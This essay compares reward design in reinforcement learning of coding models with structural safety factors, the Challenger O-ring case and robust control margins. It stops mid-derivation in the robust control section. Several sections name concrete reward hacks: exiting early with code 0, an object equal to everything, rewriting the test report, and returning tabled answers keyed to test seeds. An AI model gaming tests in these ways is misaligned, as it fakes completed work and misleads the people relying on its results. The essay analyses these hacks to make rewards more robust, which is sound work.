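# Safety factors and robust control as precedents for reward design

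## Reward functions and the two standards they can be held to

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a rule gives the result a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule is called the reward function, and writing it is called reward design. Companies use this method to train language models to write software and carry out office tasks, and the reward functions they use nearly always contain mistakes.

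Reward designers therefore have to decide how much error a reward function may contain and still be fit for use. Engineers who build bridges, aircraft and flight software have long made similar decisions, using explicit methods such as safety factors and stability margins. Those methods are possible precedents for reward design.

### A coding model and its tests

A language model can be trained to program by rewarding it for writing correct solutions to programming problems. Separate software, called the test harness, runs each program against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used a reward of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their main score was 1.0 when the tests passed and the model had also laid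 out its reasoning in the required format.

The model chooses what to write according to a learned policy, π(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible program y for a problem x. Training adjusts the policy to maximize expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this objective for language models in general.

Many current algorithms do this by comparing several programs that the model writes for the same problem. They make each program more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If one of eight programs passes, the average is 0.125, so the difference is +0.875 for the passing program and −0.125 for each of the other seven. Most versions then rescale these differences. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

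The model can earn the reward of 1 by writing a program that solves the problem, or by writing one that exits before the tests run with exit code 0, which by convention means that a program finished without error. A harness that checks only the exit code will record a pass. Golechha and colleagues deliberately left their training environment open to this trick and two others: an object that counts as equal to every other object, and a file that changes the test report to "passed".

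The true reward is what the designer wants, here a program that works. The proxy reward is the measurable score that stands in for it, here a pass on the tests. Training can use only the proxy because nobody has access to the true reward function, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states in its formal set-up. In software work, part of the gap between the two rewards comes from what tests examine. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests check the final state of the code, not how it was produced, so a model can pass by finding the original fix online or by altering the tests.

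Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails to serve the true reward or harms it. The early exit is a clear example. Tests can also reject good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions.

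### Holding the model near its starting point

One defence against a bad proxy is to limit how far training can move the model. The reference policy is the trusted starting behaviour, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler) is a training cost that grows as the policy's choices move away from those of the reference policy. With the penalty included, training maximises

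$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The divergence D is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the programs that the trained model writes.

Suppose the reference policy exits early in one program out of 1,000. A policy that always exits early but otherwise behaves like the reference has a divergence from it of ln 1000, or about 6.9. The penalty is β times this divergence, and Golechha and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At 0.02 the penalty is about 0.14, which is too small to offset the exploit's reward of 1.

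The penalty does preserve the ratio between programs that earn the same reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course that accompanies the book, derives the policy that maximises the expression above: multiply the reference probability of each program by exp(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Honest solutions and early exits both score 1, so they get the same multiplier, and the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference policy. Honest solutions still outnumber exits by 100 to 1 on a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten, but exits outnumber honest solutions by 100 to 1 on a problem that it solves one time in 100,000. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the arithmetic suggests that the exploit is most dangerous where the task is hard.

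Many developers have now dropped the penalty. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without it. In one of his own projects, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe set β to zero. He thinks rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to this kind of trouble than rewards from a learned model of human preferences.

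### The worst-case standard and the typical-case standard

A worst-case standard requires a design to work under every condition in a stated set. For the coding reward, the conditions are the programs the model could write, and none of them may score well without solving the problem. A test harness that accepts a program that exits early fails this standard, even if no model ever writes such a program.

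Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalized the standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The test-based reward is hackable, because switching from a policy that actually solves half of its problems to one that always exits early raises the expected proxy reward from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the expected true reward from 0.5 to 0. They prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Over a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist. A worst-case guarantee for a reward function therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the designer includes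 in the set.

In practice, designers work towards the standard by closing the exploits they can find. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, blocks the early-exit exploit by giving a score of zero if fewer tests run than the test group declares. It runs the model's code under a user account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected answers, and its developers attacked their own graders while building them.

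Attacks of this sort can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. Rajan had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by looking for patches that pass the tests yet behave differently from the accepted fix. With the same tests and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Some of those patches may be legitimate alternatives. If only differences on inputs described in the bug report are counted, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%, but the newer model still succeeds more than twice as often.

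Under a typical-case standard, a design must work in the conditions expected in ordinary use. The coding reward meets this standard if it correctly scores the programs that the model actually writes during training. The early exit counts against the reward only if one of those programs uses it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this idea in *Correlated Proxies*. Designers choose a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as people drive the way they usually do. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy and true reward be correlated under a base policy, which corresponds to the reference policy here. Suppose the untrained coding model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct and pass, 699 are wrong and fail, and one passes by exiting early without being correct. The correlation between passing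 and being correct is 0.998, yet if the model learned from this proxy to exit early every time, its true reward would fall from 0.3 to 0. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Since training changes what the model writes, a reward can meet the typical-case standard at the start of a run and fail it later.

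The same tests can produce quite different results under the two standards. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker found a hack for 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Among 1,344 passing submissions from five of the highest-scoring models, his review confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. The gap is only indicative, because the first figure counts tasks, the second counts submissions, and both are lower bounds. The submissions also came from a leaderboard rather than from training runs.

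His audit of actual training data found a higher rate. It covered 873 solutions from the data set used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests but differed in text from the accepted fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. One of the wrong solutions detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prewritten table. No person checked these labels, and the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how he combined two model reviews.

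### Two views of what reward does

Which standard seems reasonable depends partly on what one thinks reward does to a system. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the usual definition, in which the reward signal defines the agent's goal. Some researchers take this as a prediction that the trained system will pursue reward. A coding model that pursued reward would use the early exit as soon as it worked out that the harness accepts one, even if no program in its training had ever done so. It would try to exploit any flaw in the reward function, and a more capable system would find more flaws. Someone who expects this has good reason to want the worst-case standard.

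On the other view, reward only strengthens the behaviour that came before it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the training signal to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. The group arithmetic above fits this view. Reward scales the updates on programs that the model has already written, so it does not reinforce an exploit that the model has never written. A flaw in the reward function matters when the model exploits it during training and is rewarded. Turner concludes that designers can tolerate reward functions that would be unsafe to maximise.

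Researchers still disagree about whether reward is the optimization target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the pseudonymous writer gwern that it is, for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The answer probably depends on the kind of algorithm. Reward is closer to being the target for a system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward than for one whose training only adjusts the probabilities of past outputs.

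Rare flaws can also do harm on the second view. A model that exits early once in 1,000 programs, trained on 10,000 problems with eight attempts at each, will exit early about 80 times. The exit gets the full push of 0.875 if the other seven attempts fail, and none if they all pass. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints*, a company blog post, similarly argues that hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. Language models also begin reinforcement learning with considerable knowledge of tests and how to cheat them, since people write about both. Golechha and colleagues first trained some of their models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the three hacks, and some of those models later used the hacks.

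### Why engineering is a place to look

Removing flaws takes a lot of work, and it is hard to know when to stop. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker then found hacks in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. When Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments, they consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key mark of quality. A designer who cannot reach perfect robustness has to choose which failures to rule out and how much effort to put into it.

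Other engineers make that choice routinely. A bridge designer does not know the heaviest load the bridge will ever carry or the exact strength of every piece of steel. An aircraft's control system is based on a mathematical model that differs from the real airframe, and flight software can receive more combinations of inputs than anyone could test.

Engineers in these fields state which conditions a design must survive and how much it must have in reserve. For software, they decide how much checking a given failure would justify. They don't design for the worst case anyone can imagine, because nobody could build a bridge to carry any load, and a controller that had to work on every conceivable aircraft would fly none of them well.

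Reward design has already borrowed one device from control engineering. Lambert recounts that the first paper to train language models on human preferences by reinforcement learning used a proportional controller to adjust β, the weight of the KL penalty, and keep the model's divergence near a chosen target. The controller corrected β in proportion to the error, raising it when the model had drifted too far and lowering it when the model had drifted too little, by at most 2% at each step. Practitioners later went back to a small fixed β, or to none.

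## How structural codes set safety factors

Structural codes are the rules engineers follow when deciding how strong a building or bridge must be. Their oldest numerical rule is the safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load the engineer designs it for. A hanger that breaks at 200 kilonewtons (kN) and has to carry 100 kN has a safety factor of 2.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. Early code writers chose factors largely by judgement and adjusted them until society accepted the resulting level of safety. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) gives a British example. In the early twentieth century, the factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0. In 1939, when steel was scarce, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.8 for steel in direct tension and 1.6 for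 steel in bending. Engineers came to regard the lower values as reasonable, and after the war they settled on 1.7 for both.

A single safety factor applies the same margin to very different uncertainties. An engineer can calculate the weight of a concrete floor to within a few per cent, but can only estimate the heaviest snowfall of the next fifty years. Probabilistic methods became popular in the 1960s, but code writers thought them too complicated for daily use. As a compromise, they split the safety factor into partial factors, each for one load or one material strength.

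### From a characteristic load to a check

For example, a reinforced concrete hanger might hold up part of an office floor. The structure puts a permanent load of 100 kN on it, and people and furniture add a variable load of up to 60 kN. Under the Eurocodes, the European structural standards, the engineer checks the hanger in five steps.

1. Find the characteristic value of each load. For a permanent load this is usually close to the average. For wind and snow it is a level that the yearly maximum has only a 2% chance of exceeding.
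2. Multiply each load by its partial factor, 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. The factored load is 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225 kN.
3. Find the characteristic strength of the material, usually a value that 95% of the material exceeds. A common grade of reinforcing steel has a characteristic strength of 500 newtons per square millimetre.
4. Divide the strength by the material's partial factor. For reinforcing steel the factor is 1.15, which leaves about 435.
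5. Check that the reduced strength is at least equal to the factored load. The hanger needs about 518 square millimetres of steel.

At its full characteristic strength, that much steel would carry 259 kN, or 1.6 times the unfactored load of 160 kN. This is close to the old British factor of 1.7, but the engineer can now see which part of it covers which uncertainty. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists material factors of 1.0 for structural steel, 1.3 for timber and 1.5 for concrete in compression.

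Structures often carry several variable loads, which rarely peak together. The engineer therefore takes one at its full factored value and multiplies the others by a reduction factor, such as 0.5 for snow or 0.6 for wind.

The second generation of the Eurocodes has three formulas for combining loads, and each country chooses one. Formula 8.12 is the sum in step 2. Under formula 8.13, the engineer works out two sums and designs for the larger. The first sum has the full permanent load and a reduced variable load, and the second has 85% of the factored permanent load and the full variable load. Formula 8.14 is the same except that the first sum leaves out variable loads. For the hanger, 8.13 and 8.14 both give 205 kN, 9% less than 8.12.

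Under ASCE 7, the American standard for design loads, an engineer combining permanent and floor loads uses either 1.4 times the permanent load or the sum of 1.2 times the permanent load and 1.6 times the floor load, whichever is larger. American codes then multiply the strength by a factor below 1, such as 0.9 for a steel member yielding in tension, while the Eurocodes divide it by a factor of 1 or more.

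| Check on the hanger | Combination | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, Eurocode 8.12 | 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 | 225 kN |
| Collapse, Eurocode 8.13 | larger of 135 + 0.7 × 90 and 0.85 × 135 + 90 | 205 kN |
| Collapse, ASCE 7 | larger of 1.4 × 100 and 1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 60 | 216 kN |
| Cracking, Eurocode | 100 + 0.3 × 60 | 118 kN |

A lighter load can be more dangerous than a heavier one. A roof's own weight helps hold it down in a storm, so ASCE 7 also has a combination with only 0.9 times the permanent load and the full design wind.

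### Everyday loads and extreme loads

The last row of the table is a serviceability check. Structural engineers distinguish ultimate limits, which concern collapse, from serviceability limits, which concern whether a structure is fit for ordinary use. Concrete that cracks too widely lets in water, and a tower that sways too much makes its occupants ill, even when neither structure is at risk of collapse.

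When checking an office floor for long-term cracking, a Eurocode designer uses the load the floor carries most of the time, which is the permanent load plus 30% of the characteristic floor load. The designer applies no safety factor to either part. Reinforced concrete normally cracks in use, and the designer only has to limit the width of the cracks, typically to 0.3 or 0.4 mm.

To check the strength of an ordinary building, ASCE 7 uses a wind speed reached about once every 700 years on average, but for sway its commentary suggests much more frequent winds, some of them reached about once every ten years.

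Codes therefore apply two standards to the same structure, a typical-case standard for serviceability in ordinary use and a worst-case standard for collapse. The worst-case standard covers a limited set of conditions. The hanger must hold for every load up to 225 kN and every steel strength down to 435 MPa, but the code guarantees nothing beyond those limits. The definition of structural safety in ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, is also limited. As quoted in *Aspects of Structural Safety* (Köhler, 2021), it requires only that a structure avoid its ultimate limits with a specified reliability over a specified period.

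### The reliability index

Code writers use probability to decide how large the set should be. In the simplest case strength and load are independent, and each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The structure fails if strength minus load falls below zero. The average of that difference is the mean strength minus the mean load, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average difference and zero:

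$$\beta=\frac{\mu_R-\mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, R stands for strength and S for load. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose the mean strength is 200, the mean load is 100 and both standard deviations are 20. The reliability index is 100/√800, or about 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 1 in 5,000. If the standard deviations rise to 30 and 40, the ratio of mean strength to mean load is still 2, but the index falls to 100/50 = 2 and the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 44. The same safety factor can therefore give very different probabilities of failure, depending on how much the strength and the load vary.

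Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, does the calculation in reverse, sizing a bar for a target index of 3.8, with a standard deviation of 10% for the strength and 34% for the load. The bar's mean strength has to be about 2.6 times the mean load. If the load varied half as much, a ratio of about 2.0 would be enough.

The same reasoning produces the partial factors. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a simple method for normally distributed quantities. The design value of a strength is μ(1 − αβV), where μ is the mean, V is the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean, and α reflects how much the quantity contributes to the total uncertainty. The characteristic value is μ(1 − 1.64V), and the partial factor is the characteristic value divided by the design value. If β is 3.8, V is 0.10 and α is 0.8 (the usual Eurocode value of α for strength), the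 factor is 0.836/0.696, or 1.20. A material that varies half as much needs a factor of only 1.08.

### Choosing the target

The Eurocode's standard target is a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The target drops to 3.3, or about 1 in 2,000, where a failure would do little harm, and rises to 4.3, or about 1 in 120,000, where it would do great harm. American practice also sets stricter requirements where failure would have worse consequences. Designers use a 700-year wind for ordinary buildings, a 1,700-year wind for buildings whose failure would endanger many people, and a 3,000-year wind for essential buildings such as hospitals.

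In theory, the right target minimises the cost of construction plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure. A structure that is cheap to strengthen should then be safer than one that is expensive to strengthen. Vrouwenvelder points out that the Eurocode targets don't account for this. The code also doesn't state whether the targets were based on economic considerations or human safety, and he considers the question unresolved among code writers.

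According to Teichgräber, code writers typically set a target reliability by calculating the reliability of a representative set of structures that follow the current code and taking the average. They then adjust the partial factors until designs under the new code reach that target on average. In doing so, they assume that current practice is acceptable.

Köhler and colleagues calculated the index for 810 design cases, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode under various loads. With formula 8.12, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Those extremes correspond to nominal failure probabilities of 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000.

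The main reason is that one factor of 1.5 covers all variable loads, although snow is much less predictable than the load on an office floor. When Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ, the best fit was 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. This reduced the standard deviation of the reliability index from 0.46 to 0.24. They present these values as preliminary, but the reduction shows how much precision the codes lose by using a single factor for simplicity.

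Some of the safety in a code comes from cautious standard models, such as a wind model that tends to overestimate the load, as well as from the factors. Teichgräber calls this caution "hidden safety". If an engineer switches to a more accurate model and keeps the old factor, part of the protection is lost, even though nobody decided to remove it.

### Dangers without a probability

Since the factors are based on probability, engineers could in principle drop them and design for a target probability. An early paper, *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, argued for something close to this, treating the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, however, Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue that probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but that safety factors are indispensable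 for dangers that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to.

Hansson's earlier paper, which gives the fuller argument, lists five things that safety factors are supposed to compensate for: higher loads than expected, worse material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can describe the first two with probability distributions, but even for these they have little data at the extremes, where failures happen. Several distributions may fit the same test results equally well but differ greatly in their tails.

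If the first example above used lognormal distributions, which engineers also commonly use, instead of normal ones, the probability of failure would rise from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,400, even with both means and both standard deviations unchanged.

Hansson's other three sources of failure are errors in the theory or in its application. A calculation cannot easily include the chance that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder whose analysis shows that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would still put in the lifeboats, because the analysis could be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

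Defenders of the probabilistic approach accept much of this. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international expert group, rejects reading failure probabilities as real-world frequencies because the data are nearly always too scarce. Its *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* says a failure probability is still meaningful given a stated set of models. Vrouwenvelder treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so that the same calculation can include both natural variation and ignorance. Engineers can then revise the result when they learn more, such as when an inspector finds a crack.

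Engineers can account fairly well for imperfect theory because they can estimate its errors by comparing predictions with tests. Köhler and colleagues treat the error in each strength model as a separate random variable. For steel beams in bending, real capacity averages 15% more than the model predicts. For concrete in compression, it averages 3% less, with a spread of 14%.

Structural reliability analysis is weaker on human error and unknown ways of failing. Vrouwenvelder writes that a meaningful link between it and the analysis of human error is still far off. Engineers deal with mistakes mainly through quality assurance, and with unforeseen events through robustness, designing structures so that local damage does not make the whole structure collapse. The 1983 paper *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* proposed describing safety by two numbers instead of one, the theoretical failure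 probability and a separate measure of proneness to gross error.

The excluded dangers may also be the ones that matter most. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues observe that structures do not typically fail because a conventional load peaks. If so, the calculated index leaves out much of what makes structures fail. Safety factors don't protect against all of these dangers either. Extra steel helps if an engineer has underestimated a load by 20%, but does little if a builder has left out a connection. Hansson's own example, the lifeboat, is a second barrier rather than a larger safety factor.

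### The Challenger's "safety factor of three"

A safety factor can also be wrong because it is based on the wrong measurement. In January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel boosters, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and hot gas had eroded some of the rings on earlier flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, examined how NASA had come to accept this erosion.

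On one earlier Shuttle flight, erosion had reached a third of an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so NASA officials concluded that there was a safety factor of three. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed and it had no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

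A standard definition supports Feynman. *Safety Factors and Exposure Limits* (Hansson, 2010) defines a safety factor as the largest burden believed to cause no damage, divided by the largest burden allowed. The burden of an ordinary flight had already damaged the rings, so by this definition the factor was below 1.

NASA also had a formula for predicting the erosion, but it came from fitting a curve to data, not from understanding the cause. Some data points were twice the predicted value and others were half. With errors that large and a poorly understood process, nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

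Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for half the time that two test samples had survived. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some of the shuttle engine's blades had cracks after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. In later tests, blades had cracks after 1,150 seconds. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

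A developer who sees a low rate of reward hacking could make the same mistake. Rajan confirmed 0.9% of passing DeepSWE submissions as wrong. A developer might conclude that the tests have a large safety margin, because hacking could become many times more common before it dominated the results. Feynman would object that the tests are meant to reject wrong programs and failed to do so in each of those cases.

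The rate is arguably worse evidence than the erosion was. The depth of the erosion at least showed how much rubber was left, but an early exit gets either the full reward or nothing, so there is no partial damage to measure. The 0.9% rate measures how often certain models submitted a wrong program that passed, not how often a model will do so after more training, when the policy may have moved towards the flaw because exploiting it earns reward.

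An observed failure rate of zero gives only limited assurance. Feynman notes that a run of flights without failure shows little more than that the chance of failure is probably below one divided by the number of flights. If a reviewer finds no hacks in 1,000 randomly chosen programs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A training run that produces 80,000 programs could then contain 240 hacks, even if the model's behaviour did not change.

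A reward function can still be usable if some hacking occurs. Concrete cracks in ordinary use, and engineers accept the cracks because they expected them, understand them and set a limit on their width in advance. Feynman mentions that the aviation regulator was considering rules that would give credit for the time between the first crack in a blade and its fracture. The rules would apply only where engineers had analysed that time with known models, within the range of their experience and with thoroughly tested materials.

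A reward designer could try to meet similar conditions by setting a tolerable rate of hacks before training starts and finding out how each wrong program passed. The rate would apply only to models and tasks like those already examined. If the designer discovers hacks during training and then decides their rate is acceptable, the reasoning is much closer to NASA's.

### The record behind the numbers

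Codes can state a target such as 3.8 because engineers have a long record to work from. Weather stations have measured yearly snow and wind for generations, and laboratories have broken large numbers of steel, timber and concrete samples. Builders have put up many structures under known rules, and few of those structures have collapsed.

Even this record provides less evidence than it may appear to. According to *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a finished structure, and they generally do not know its real reserve of strength because most structures never collapse. Köhler and colleagues report an average reliability index of 3.74 for Formula 8.12 and 3.48 for Formula 8.14, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 4,000. Different countries have used different formulas for some 20 years, and nobody has reported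 higher failure rates as a result. This supports the view that all of the formulas are acceptable, but it cannot confirm the calculated probabilities.

Reward functions have nothing comparable to a snow record. The "load" on a reward function is, roughly, a model's ability and tendency to find flaws in it, and that changes with each new model. Against the same tests, the newer of Rajan's two attacking models found hacks for more than twice as many tasks as the older one. If the load can grow that much from one model to the next, measurements from past models are of little use for setting a safety factor.

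The strength of a test harness is no easier to record, because each harness has its own flaws and a measurement on one may reveal little about another. A steel mill, by contrast, produces thousands of nearly identical bars, so tests on some of them are informative about the rest.

Reward hacks are also harder to count than bridge collapses, because a successful hack is logged as a pass. Even Rajan's audit of training data produced a range of estimates, because its two model reviews sometimes disagreed.

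Structural engineers can use the average reliability of current buildings as a target because the public has lived with those buildings and accepts their safety. Calibrating reward design to existing practice in the same way would not solve the problem, because many current reward functions have known exploits. A target based on their average would make the current level of hacking the standard.

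Reward designers can, however, collect data on failures more easily than structural engineers can. Nobody can load thousands of finished bridges until they break, but a laboratory can train a model against a flawed harness, record when hacking starts and repeat the run with a different model or flaw. Over time, such experiments could produce a usable record for a particular type of harness and family of models. The record would need updating for each new generation, much as code writers recalibrate their factors when a new building material appears. At present, anyone who calculated a reliability index for a reward function would have to assume the distributions. In the strength and load example above, changing only the assumed distribution more than tripled the calculated probability of failure.

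## How robust control guarantees stability over a set of possible systems

In robust control, a branch of control engineering that took shape in the late 1970s, the engineer states how far the real system may differ from its mathematical model, then proves that the design works for every system within that limit. The proof holds regardless of how likely each system is, so it does not need the probability distributions that a reliability index does.

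### Feedback, gain margin and phase margin

In control engineering, the plant is the system to be controlled, such as an aircraft, a reactor or a motor. A feedback controller measures the plant's output, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Cruise control, for example, compares a car's speed with the speed the driver set and opens the throttle if the car is too slow.

Feedback can also make a system unstable, because corrections take time to have an effect. If the car's speed rises and falls in a regular wave, a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error it was meant to remove. If the correction is also larger than the original error, the wave grows with each pass around the loop.

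The gain of a loop is the factor by which a wave grows or shrinks in one trip around it. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much delay can be added before the loop becomes unstable, measured in degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle of the wave.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) works through a loop with the response

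$$L(s)=\frac{25}{s^3+10s^2+10s+10}$$

Setting s to jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response to a wave of frequency ω. The controller subtracts the output from the target, so a wave that returns upside down reinforces itself. At 3.16 radians per second, or about one cycle every two seconds, the response is −25/90, so the wave returns upside down at 28% of its original size and dies away. With 3.6 times the gain, it would return at full size and persist, so the gain margin is 3.6. At 1.78 radians per second, the wave returns at full size but 29.1 degrees short of upside down. The phase margin is therefore 29.1 degrees, which an extra delay of about 0.29 seconds would eliminate.

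Flight-control standards typically require a gain margin of 6 decibels in each direction, so the gain can double or halve, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the reasons an American military specification gives for requiring margins. They include errors in the mathematical model, manufacturing tolerances, wear, changes in the environment and maintenance mistakes. This resembles Hansson's list of what a structural safety factor has to cover, and Seiler and colleagues describe stability margins as a type of safety factor.

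Each margin allows for only one kind of change, but real hardware varies in gain and timing together. Measurements on many hard disk drives, supplied by Seagate, show both kinds of variation at high frequencies, where the simple design model is no longer accurate. Seiler and colleagues also describe a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and stays stable if its gain doubles, yet can be destabilised by a small change in gain and timing together. They warn that automated design can improve both margins while making a loop more fragile. Engineers working by hand rarely had this problem because their controllers had too few adjustable parts. The two margins are proxies for robustness, and a strong enough optimiser can raise them without making the loop more robust.

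### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

From the late 1950s, theorists developed methods for calculating the best controller for a system. In linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) control, the designer specifies a linear model of the plant, a description of the random noise, and a cost that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort. The designer then calculates the controller with the lowest average cost. This is a typical-case standard because it averages over the expected noise and assumes the plant model is exact.

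Early applications were disappointing. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, a short history of the field, recall an LQG controller for a Trident submarine that made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. Researchers at MIT had provided some theoretical reassurance in 1975 and 1976, when they proved that an optimal controller that measures every state variable of the plant has generous stability margins. The system stays stable if the controller's gain falls by up to half (6 decibels) or rises without limit, or if its phase shifts by up to 60 degrees.

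Most real controllers measure only some of the variables, and with noise. An LQG controller estimates the rest with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the plant model and corrects its estimates with each new measurement. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that such controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables:

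$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

A dot means a rate of change, u is the control action, w is a random disturbance, and y is the only measurement, which includes noise v. Without control, x₁ and x₂ both grow exponentially. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q penalises errors more heavily. The disturbance has strength n, and the measurement noise has strength 1.

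The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated variables by −f, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). Its filter corrects each estimate by d times the measurement error, where d = 2 + √(4 + n). When the real actuator is m times as strong as the modeled one, stability requires 1 + (1 − m)fd to be positive, so the loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd).

If q and n are both 60, then f and d are both 10 and the upper limit on m is 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than the model's will destabilise the loop. If the controller could measure both variables exactly, the same f of 10 would keep the plant stable for every m above 0.2.

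Larger values of q or n bring the upper limit arbitrarily close to 1. Small values don't help much, since f and d are always greater than 4, which keeps the limit below 1.0625. In this example, lowering the penalty on control effort or raising the assumed noise level makes the design more fragile, although engineers had often regarded both changes as ways to make a design less sensitive.

The weakness comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each control action using the actuator strength assumed in the model. If the real actuator is stronger, the prediction is wrong by an amount proportional to the control action. The design allows for random noise, but this error isn't random and feeds back into the next action.

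Doyle concluded that LQG designers have to check the margins of each design, as engineers using older methods always had. Not every LQG controller is fragile, however. In the example, one disturbance acts equally on both variables. If it entered only where the control action does, a designer could recover nearly all of the full-state margins by assuming a very strong disturbance. The full-state guarantee was also weaker than it seemed. For plants with several control inputs, Lehtomaki and colleagues give an optimal full-state controller whose gain margins are vanishingly small because of an unusual penalty on control effort. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, later called the idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

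### A model with a bounded error

The remedy was to include the model's error in the design problem. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe the real plant P as

$$P=P_0\,(1+W\Delta)$$

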